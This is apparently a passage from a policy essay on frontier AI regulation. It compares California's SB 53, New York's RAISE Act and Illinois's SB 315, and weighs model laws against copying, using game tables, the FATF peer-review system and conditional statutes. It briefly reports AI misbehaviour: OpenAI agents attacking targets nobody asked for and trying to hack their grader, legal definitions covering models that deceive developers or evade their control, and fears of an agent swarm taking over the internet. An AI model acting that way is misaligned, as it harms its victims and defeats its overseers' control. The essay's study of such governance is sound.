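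Voluntary pledges carry the same risk, and governments keep making them. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November 2026 governments, researchers and large AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Nobody yet knows whether the pledge will lead to binding rules or make them seem less urgent.

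The comparison with electronic commerce probably overstates the danger that a model law would reduce demand for a treaty on inspections and limits on training. The 2005 convention added little to laws that already worked, whereas a country that had enacted a model law on frontier AI would have as much reason as before to want a treaty. The danger is greater for incident reports, because a common form and a habit of sharing might satisfy most governments even without a duty to warn one another.

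Drafters could reduce the risk by preparing for a treaty in the model law. One article could authorise the national regulator to share confidential reports with a future international body, and another could let it admit foreign inspectors once a treaty was in force. Legislators who enacted these articles would do some of the work of ratification in advance, though Australia's absence from the 2005 convention suggests that this may not be enough.

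## The case that laws converge by copying, without an international text

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of three American states signed laws on frontier AI whose central definitions match almost word for word, though no commission had prepared a common text. People who think an international text is unnecessary expect this pattern to continue. In their view, the first legislature to act gives the others a text to copy, and the copies stay close because the same few companies and experts advise all the legislatures.

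### From a veto in California to a law in Illinois

The sequence began with SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have placed duties on AI developers, auditors and the companies that supply computing power, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites experts who said that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

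Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell a state office about critical safety incidents. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but added that not all of them reported consistently enough.

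New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to California's. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported this, citing people who had seen the document. Hochul publicly objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

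The bill's sponsors won back a few provisions in negotiation. Hochul signed the act on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The San Francisco Public Press counted 455 lines in the amendment, more than twice the length of the law it replaced. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", the tendency of other places to follow rules made in California's capital.

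Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled in significant part on those of California and New York. A month earlier, two members of Congress from opposite parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the laws of all three states, including the Illinois bill, which Pritzker had not yet signed.

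### What legislators copied and what they changed

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
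- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The three laws also have the same exceptions to this definition, the same compute threshold, the same four kinds of critical safety incident and the same ten topics that a developer's framework must cover. Drafters made only small changes. New York's law requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", and Illinois's adds research to the purposes for which sharing a model does not count as deploying it.

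Copying also preserved the weak points. Under all three laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft.

A smaller slip shows how closely the Illinois drafters followed New York. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners, and its penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without one. The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". The bill text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same undefined phrase in the same place.

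Legislators agreed less on the duties than on the definitions. The table shows five provisions that were added or dropped along the way, and is based on the bill texts, Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* and the CSIS study.

| Provision | California SB 53 | RAISE, earlier versions | RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that are too risky | No | Yes | No | No |
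| Independent audit or evaluation | Disclosure only | Required | Disclosure only | Required yearly from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement naming the developer's owners | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Audit requirements changed the most. California legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached Newsom. New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Both states ended up requiring developers only to disclose how far they had used outside evaluators. Illinois then made audits compulsory. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, must see the unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

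The federal draft goes further by requiring auditors to hold a federal licence and to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had complied, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft keeps most of the state definitions but corrects that of a critical safety incident, which would no longer require actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights could count. It also omits the case of a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which all three states cover.

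This history supports the case for copying in one important respect. Legislators who copy other states' laws can also revive provisions that those states rejected and correct earlier drafters' mistakes. Illinois legislators took their definitions from California and the ownership statement from New York, and added an audit that both states had rejected.

### Nine frameworks compared

The CSIS study, the broadest comparison of frontier AI rules, covers nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six are American state laws or bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The seventh is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The other two are the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises, and a framework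 that Anthropic proposed for legislators to use.

The researchers recorded which obligations each of the nine texts contained. All nine require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and take measures to reduce those risks. Nearly all also require developers to protect their models against theft.

The nine texts differ much more in what they cover. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and its AI Office can add smaller models by name. American legislators define a catastrophe as many deaths or very large losses, while the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. A developer could therefore owe the full set of duties in Europe and none in California for the same model.

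The agreement among the nine frameworks is less impressive than it looks. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 share most of their wording, and the Massachusetts bill moved in the same direction, so these four are close to being versions of one text. CSIS also chose frameworks that deal with frontier safety, and none of them comes from China. Recording obligations by type can also hide differences in detail. For example, CSIS lists a typical reporting deadline of 15 days for Illinois, but the deadline in the bill text is 72 hours.

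A developer can publish a framework without managing its risks well. According to CSIS, the non-profit SaferAI rated risk management weak or very weak at every company that had published one, and the highest score was 34%. So far the wording of the laws has converged, but no one can show that practice has converged as much.

### Parallel development or the Brussels effect

According to CSIS, the first influential government document on frontier AI was American, President Biden's executive order of October 2023. EU negotiators used the order's compute threshold as a benchmark for their own, and most of the state bills adopted it. CSIS therefore rejects the "Brussels effect" as an explanation for frontier AI, though many scholars would expect any common rule on AI to come from the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term for the way EU rules spread, as companies adopt them worldwide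 and other governments imitate them.

CSIS describes what followed as "coevolution", in which the same people worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. Some of the same civil society organisations took part in both California and the EU, some with money from the same donors. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied or advised nearly everywhere.

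This account fits relations between Europe and America better than it fits the American states. New York's governor copied California's text and then edited it. CSIS itself suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because legislators elsewhere moved quickly towards it once it had passed. The definitions match where legislators copied a text, but where only the experts and companies overlapped, the laws contain the same kinds of duty and apply them to different models and harms.

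Shared experts are also poor evidence against EU influence, since they can carry ideas in either direction. At least one American bill openly borrowed from Europe. A rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let a developer meet part of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for the Code of Practice.

The evidence for EU influence is stronger in Latin America. An International Bar Association analysis found that Chile, Peru, Brazil and El Salvador had introduced or advanced AI legislation, according to Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*. Several of these initiatives sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. Chile's bill, for example, would put stricter duties on high-risk uses. Lawyers the association consulted said the EU model suited the region, which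 already had a similar regulatory culture in data protection. They also warned that the model's requirements for documentation, testing and incident reporting could strain regulators and small companies.

Borrowing in Asia has been more mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. But its safety duties for very large models start at the American compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Korean legislators seem to have taken the structure from the EU and the number from the United States, although resemblance alone does not prove copying.

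Most of the EU rules that have spread concern how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for instance, and do little to settle how a developer should train or test a frontier model. For rules on training and testing, legislators have more often copied SB 53, but so far only within the United States.

### Who writes the template

When no public body prepares a common text, someone else does. Anthropic, for example, offered its framework as one that governments could apply "at the federal, state, or international level". It would cover only the largest developers and mainly require them to disclose their safety practices. CSIS included it because Anthropic published it during the debates on the state bills to influence them.

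A company that writes the rules for its own industry has a conflict of interest, and critics see its effects in the laws that passed. City & State (2025) reported that SB 53 had itself become law only after significant changes that powerful AI developers wanted. The San Francisco Public Press said the matching texts in California and New York demonstrated the industry's power over legal language. The deletions support the critics, because the shutdown requirement, the release ban and the early audit duties that were dropped would all have forced developers to do something new.

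But industry did not get everything it wanted. Anthropic's framework contained no measures to protect models from theft, but California, New York and Illinois all require developers to address that risk. Illinois passed an audit requirement after companies had helped defeat such requirements elsewhere. Developers also have useful knowledge, since nobody else has carried out the largest training runs or written the internal rules for them. A legislature that refused to use industry drafts would probably write a worse law.

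An official drafting body would not keep lobbyists away either. In *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999) studied the Uniform Law Commission, which writes uniform acts for American states. They argued that interest groups may get more for their money by lobbying the commission than by lobbying every legislature, because one success at the commission can spread to many states. Its members had few resources for checking what lobbyists told them, and held long meetings around the country that stretched the travel budgets of poorly funded groups. Their example was banks and finance companies, whose dominance had led to clear rules in their favour in parts of American commercial law. Frontier AI developers are few, rich and expert, and could become dominant in the same way.

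One clear advantage of an international body over copying is that a Kenyan or Peruvian official at UNCITRAL could object to a definition while delegates were still drafting it. The same official had no seat in Sacramento and could only accept or reject the finished text. CSIS notes that voices from the global South were conspicuously absent from the process it describes.

### The danger of agreeing too early

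Larry Ribstein and Bruce Kobayashi, who both taught law at George Mason University, thought that reformers overrated uniformity in general. In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996), they found that states tended to adopt the commission's proposals where the benefits of a common rule exceeded its costs. But the commission also produced many proposals on subjects where uniformity was not worth having, and states adopted some of them because of its prestige. They concluded that central drafting may be "both unnecessary and perverse" in many cases.

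Their example of the alternative was the limited liability company, which states introduced one by one before any uniform act existed. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1995), in *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, found that the statutes had become significantly alike on points where uniformity had net benefits. They also found that herd behaviour, in which states simply follow one another, did not explain the result. The commission eventually drafted uniform acts anyway. Grossman (2014), in *Casual Convergence in Unincorporated Entity Law*, observed that by 2014 most states had drafted their laws on partnerships and similar businesses from one of the commission's acts.

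Kobayashi and Ribstein argue that the disadvantages of uniformity are greatest when technology is changing quickly. In the 1999 article they considered a uniform act on software licences, which the commission approved that July. Its drafters had to write rules on matters such as contracts made by "electronic agents" before anyone knew how well the rules would work. If circumstances changed, the commission would have to revise the act, and states would have different versions until all of them had adopted the revision. Kobayashi and Ribstein doubted that many states would adopt the act, and only Virginia and Maryland did.

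Frontier AI changes at least as quickly, and early agreement on its rules might have discouraged audit requirements. If a commission had written a model law in the autumn of 2025, based on the rules legislators accepted at the time, it would probably have left audits optional. Illinois legislators might then have felt pressure to omit an audit requirement for the sake of uniformity.

But copying can cause the same problem. The lock-in that CSIS describes is a kind of early uniformity, and it came from one state's political bargain. New York had a different approach ready, with a release ban and much larger fines, but its governor gave it up before anyone could see how it worked. Legislatures that replace their own text with another state's don't carry out the experiments Ribstein and Kobayashi wanted.

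Companies reply that differing state laws are expensive. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group in New York, welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced "patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. Kobayashi and Ribstein accepted that when laws differ, companies spend time and money finding out which law applies and what it requires. With a common text, companies can also use court decisions from other states as guidance.

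That reply is weaker for frontier developers than for most businesses. A shop that buys software cannot afford to research another state's law before each purchase, and Kobayashi and Ribstein thought uniformity most valuable in such cases. The main duties under the three state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can pay lawyers to read all three. Conflicting duties would be a more serious problem than differing ones. Regulators would also find it easier to compare incident reports if developers used the same categories.

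Kobayashi and Ribstein wanted the parties to a software contract to choose which state's law governed it. That would not work here either, because the people a frontier model might harm have not signed a contract. The two scholars also conceded that uniform laws are unlikely to solve "spillovers", the costs that one state's law imposes on people elsewhere, because a legislature that gains from exporting a cost has no reason to adopt a uniform act that would stop it. It has no more reason to copy another state's law that would do the same.

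### From American states to other countries

American states are unusually well placed to copy from one another. They write laws in the same language, and a New York drafter can take a clause from a California law and change only the name of the agency. The same companies operate in both states, and key state lawmakers coordinated their bills. The three governors who signed these laws also belong to the same party. Three states enacted these laws in nine months, which is a quick start, but states adopted the commission's act on electronic transactions much faster. That act was less controversial, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an official text can spread faster than an unofficial one.

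Nobody is responsible for keeping the copies alike. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If California's legislature changes them, New York and Illinois will keep the old wording until they amend their own laws. New York's financial regulator can issue its own rules in the meantime. A sponsor such as UNCITRAL could at least publish one revised text for all three states to follow.

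So far, countries have copied ideas from each other more than wording. The EU took the idea of a compute threshold from the American debate but set its own number. Latin American legislators are adapting the EU's risk categories to local institutions. No foreign legislature is known to have enacted SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. That definition is recent and depends partly on American criminal law for terms such as "theft by false pretense".

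China is the hardest case for the theory. It has its own leading developers, and the Chinese scholars' model law requires a licence for listed activities, whereas SB 53 relies on publication. If other governments copy the laws of whichever large market matters most to their companies, the result could be American, European and Chinese families of law, each fairly uniform within itself.

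## Which AI rules states would follow without an enforceable promise

Two countries that want a common form for reporting AI incidents mainly need to know which form the other will use, so a model law, or even plain copying, could be enough. If they want to cap training runs, each needs to know that the other will keep to the cap even when it would gain from breaking it, which makes the case for a treaty much stronger.

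### A common form and a common limit

Suppose countries A and B are each writing an incident law. A's officials have designed a short form that developers must send within three days, and B's officials have designed a long one due within 15 days. Both governments care more about using the same form than about which form they use, because a single report would then serve both. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the country in question.

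| | B uses the short form | B uses the long form |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the short form** | A: 4, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| **A uses the long form** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 4 |

If a commission recommends the short form and B expects A to adopt it, B's score falls from 3 to 1 if it insists on the long form. A would lose even more by switching. This is a coordination problem, in which each state wants to do what the others do, so none gains by deviating once they have a common rule. B's delegates may argue hard for the long form during drafting, but once they have lost, they have no reason to sabotage the result, and nobody needs to inspect B's regulator.

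*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) offers four explanations for why states so often sign texts that do not bind them. One concerns simple coordination problems. Guzman and Meyer argue that in these cases any method of choosing a focal point (the option everyone expects everyone else to settle on) will produce compliance, so states may choose a non-binding text because it takes less bureaucratic work than a treaty. By the same logic, one state could copy another's statute. Guzman and Meyer rank this explanation as the least significant of the four, so it would be unwise to assume that most AI rules are this easy to coordinate.

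Now suppose the same two countries each host a leading developer and are considering a limit on the size of training runs. Both think a race is dangerous and would rather both keep to the limit than both exceed it. But each would gain most, in money and military power, if only its own developer exceeded the limit.

| | B limits training | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits training** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
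| **A does not** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B limits training, A scores 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B does not, A scores 2 by going ahead and 1 by holding back. Going ahead is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both countries therefore end up with 2, although both could have had 3. This is a restraint problem, and a model law recommending the limit would not change any number in the table, even if both governments sincerely agreed with it.

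The tables also show which features of a legal text matter for which rule. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define "hard" law as combining precision, binding obligation and delegation to a third party, and "soft" law as anything weaker on one or more of these. A model law can be as precise as any treaty, but it creates no obligation between states. The incident form needs little besides precision, since a rule that said only "report serious incidents promptly" would leave A and B with different forms. For the training limit, precision helps only if something also deters cheating.

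### How much a binding promise adds

Guzman and Meyer explain that a state that breaks a treaty may damage its reputation, suffer retaliation, or see the other parties stop complying too. In the training table, A gains one point by abandoning the limit while B keeps it. If A lost two points for breaking a treaty, it would keep the limit, but if it lost only half a point, A would still abandon the limit. Guzman and Meyer think that even a total loss of reputation may not deter some violations, partly because outsiders often cannot see who broke the rule.

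A state loses even less by abandoning a model law than by breaking a nonbinding promise to other states. Guzman and Meyer write mainly about such promises, which include joint declarations, but a parliament that enacts a model law makes no promise to other states.

Governments can still have good reasons to avoid a binding text on a subject where compliance is burdensome. Retaliation hurts both the offender and the country that retaliates, so if breaches are likely, the parties may lose more through punishment than they gain through better compliance. Governments may also expect the rule to go out of date. If developers found a cheaper way to train dangerous models, a state could depart from an old compute threshold and hope that others followed, which might be quicker than renegotiating a treaty. But the same freedom makes it easier to depart from the threshold for selfish reasons. Guzman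 and Meyer also expect a government to win stricter terms in exchange for agreeing to leave a text non-binding, so a model law might contain a training limit that is tougher, at least on paper, than any treaty's.

States have sometimes restrained themselves without a binding promise. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. President Reagan announced that the country would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and Guzman and Meyer report that both countries kept to them for several years. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

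This worked for a time because the two sides faced the same choice repeatedly. Each could watch the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and either could resume building if the other cheated. Governments would find it harder to sustain limits on training runs this way. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. One hidden run might also produce a lead that the other side could not make up, whereas a few extra missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads.

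### Where the AI rules fall

Agreeing on definitions and forms for incident reports is close to pure coordination. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says international action on sharing incidents is achievable. She suggests that countries could detect incidents and share information about them jointly instead of each building its own surveillance system. She prefers to leave to national governments whatever they can handle themselves.

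In September 2026, during President Xi's state visit, Washington and Beijing struck a narrow deal that provides for a channel to warn each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote of "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". Both governments thought the channel worth agreeing on even though they use different names for the technology. They will also need a shared idea of which incidents to report, and a recommended definition could supply one.

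Limits on AI training are the clearest example of rules that states would be tempted to break without an enforceable promise. The longer a rule delays training, the stronger the temptation. A milder rule, such as a duty to notify the developer's own government before a large training run, imposes little burden and gives rivals almost nothing to exploit.

Evaluation rules raise both problems. Regulators in A and B both want developers to use the same test for whether a model helps people build biological weapons, so that regulators can compare results and developers don't have to test twice. Agreeing on the test is like agreeing on the form. But suppose A's regulator requires specialists to spend six weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of the model, while B's accepts a two-day automated run. Both countries can truthfully report that the model passed the common test, but B's developers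 reach the market more than a month earlier, and some of A's may consider moving.

This advantage carries a risk for B, because a dangerous model released there can harm its own people. That gives B's government a reason to test seriously. The reason is weaker for harms that spread across borders, such as an epidemic, since B suffers only part of the harm but keeps most of the profit. A model law could therefore do a lot to standardize test methods, but much less to keep regulators equally strict about applying them.

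### Embarrassing reports and profitable precautions

Incident reporting becomes less cooperative when the incident is embarrassing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that was grading their performance. The incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so a law that covered only incidents causing death or injury would not have applied.

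A government whose companies build such agents might prefer that narrow definition, while one whose hospitals and banks are the likely targets might want a wider one. Choosing the form is therefore a coordination problem, but getting it filled in honestly also takes some restraint, because the first government could agree to the wording and still let its developers classify a serious attack as a minor fault. Developers that reported fully might lose foreign customers or face lawsuits, while a rival country that reported nothing would look safer than it was.

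A government that fails to report an attack faces some risks that a government exceeding a training limit does not. Victims abroad may discover the attack themselves, and the government then looks worse than if it had reported it. Members of a warning network can also stop sending warnings to a country that never sends any. Countries that limit training can't exclude others from the benefits in the same way, because if country A limits training, country B is safer whether or not it does the same.

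Other rules may be easier to adopt than the training table implies because they benefit a country whatever others do. Suppose that requiring protection against model theft is worth two extra points to any country, because it keeps a valuable file away from spies. Adding those points to the table, A scores 5 by adopting the rule and 4 by not adopting it if B adopts it, and 3 rather than 2 if B does not. A should then adopt the rule without any promise from B. A model law would be useful simply as a guide to writing the rule.

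Amodei thinks many precautions are like this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When a new recruit cites a responsible practice as a reason for joining Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This is one executive's recollection about companies, not states, but if he is right, governments could require such practices at little cost to their own industry.

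Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that leads by example also has to stay near the front, which speeds up the capabilities race. He considers the "top" that Anthropic has reached woefully inadequate. The precautions that attract recruits are probably also the cheaper ones. Nobody has shown that a company or a country profits from not training a much more powerful model while its rivals train theirs.

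The scores for training depend on what governments believe about the danger as well as on commerce. If both governments came to fear that a very large training run might escape control and harm their own citizens, the reward for going ahead alone might fall from 4 to 2.5. A would then prefer to hold back if B held back, since 3 is more than 2.5, but would still go ahead if B went ahead, since 2 is more than 1. Each government would only need to be confident that the other would hold back. Persuasive evidence of danger could therefore make a limit on training a rule that states keep with much weaker guarantees. Most of the American government's public statements suggest that it does not see the danger this way.

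### What AI executives said about slowing down

The heads of the leading Western developers came closer to that view in September 2026. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his first essay, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded within about an hour that "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

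Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not propose halting training.

Amodei set out a plan in three steps, and promised only the first without waiting for anyone else:

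- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

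This division matches the two kinds of problem quite closely. A company that lets in evaluators loses little if its rivals refuse, while one that slows down could lose its lead. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators, though some other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

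Critics doubted the promises for opposite reasons. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison between evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that supervisors are listened to because the government can punish banks severely. He also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

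Sacks's dare is a little unfair, since a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to restrain itself first. But Anthropic has since met part of it. On 30 November it announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

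Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic has imposed on itself a wait between a sixth and a quarter as long, which is roughly what one would expect from the training table if the company is sincere but has competitors. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not think the precautions would ruin it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence that safety is profitable, and it doesn't show how investors would react to a 90-day wait.

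On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

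A national statute could do more than the accord even without a treaty. If Congress required every American developer to wait 90 days, none would lose ground to another by waiting. They could still lose ground to Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their companies' lead. Suppose that lead is nine months, each new generation of models waits the full 90 days, and Chinese developers never wait. The lead would be gone after three generations. Until then, the United States could impose the rule without any promise from Beijing, and a good model text could help Congress write it. After that, the United States would be in the position of country A.

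### A non-binding standard with consequences

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had some success with a restraint problem using recommendations alone. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its 40 recommendations. These are expensive to follow because banks must check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. A country that lets its banks skip the checks can attract deposits from countries that require them.

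FATF's main tool is peer review. Experts from other countries read a government's laws, visit its regulators, and grade both the laws and their results. If the grades are bad enough and the government does not fix the problems in time, FATF puts the country on a public "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. A stricter "black list" has included Iran and North Korea for years. FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors read the lists and become warier of the countries on them.

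Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country went on the grey list. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because listed countries often have other troubles that scare investors. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks moved money away from listed countries and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism.

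The laws have changed more than the behaviour. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. For finding out who really owns a company, 52% had adequate laws but only 9% were getting adequate results. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested compliance for *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as customers and emailing thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

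FATF is also more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on company ownership, but FATF never put the country on either list. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

### What an AI version would need

A model law on frontier AI could have a similar review system. Experts from several countries would check whether each enacting state had a working regulator, whether developers' reports reached it, and whether it acted on bad test results. Evaluators with access to the developers could supply some of the facts. Without this second kind of check, a state could earn a good grade by enacting the text and then ignoring it, as many did with rules on company ownership.

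The reviewers would also need somebody to act on their list. Banks avoid grey-listed countries partly because their own regulators may punish them for handling dirty money. Hospitals, banks and governments that buy AI services might avoid models from a listed country if their insurers charged more or their regulators held them responsible for any harm. Companies that sell chips or rent out data centres could apply more pressure, since a developer cannot train a large model without them. Few of these businesses now have a legal reason to care how strictly a foreign government supervises its AI developers, so countries would have to create one in their own laws.

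The biggest obstacle is that the United States and China would be on the list. The governments that founded FATF controlled the main financial centres and wanted other countries to stop undercutting them. In frontier AI, the United States and China control most of the chips, data centres and leading developers, and their restraint matters most. FATF did not list the United States over anonymous companies, so a newer and weaker body would be very unlikely to list it over training runs.

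A list could work better against third countries. If the United States and China had already agreed on a limit, a developer might try to move a forbidden training run to a country with cheap electricity and a government willing to allow it. FATF's grey list has at various times included the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and South Africa, so this kind of pressure is not limited to very small countries. A list could help stop developers from evading an agreement between the two largest hosts, but it could not bring about that agreement.

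### Laws that wait for each other

The training table shows what A would gain from a conditional statute, one that takes effect only when named other states enact the same text. If A passes an ordinary statute and B does nothing, A gets its worst result, a score of 1. With a conditional statute, A's developers carry on as before until B acts, and both countries score 2. If B enacts the same text, both laws take effect together and both countries score 3. As long as the laws stay in force and both governments apply them, A can't do worse by enacting the conditional limit than by doing nothing.

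Drafters could also make the law lapse if any of the named states repeals its own. State B could then gain from repealing only until state A's developers restarted, so it would have much less reason to repeal. Together, the two clauses would work much like the reciprocal bargain over SALT II, without either parliament having to promise the other anything.

If the list includes every country with a large data centre, any one of them can block the law for all the others. If it leaves out China, American legislators may think the limit favours Chinese developers. Somebody would also have to decide whether a text that B had altered was still the same text. Macao's version of the rule on signatures would have raised that question.

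Another weakness is that legislators can easily vote for a conditional law, because it may never bind anyone. In 2013 Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food, to take effect only after four other states had passed similar laws. One of the four had to border Connecticut, and the northeastern states among them had to have more than 20 million people in total. Vermont passed a law without such a condition the next year, and it took effect in July 2016. Congress displaced the state laws later that month, before Connecticut's had taken effect. Similarly, many states could have "enacted" a conditional training limit before any developer had changed its plans.

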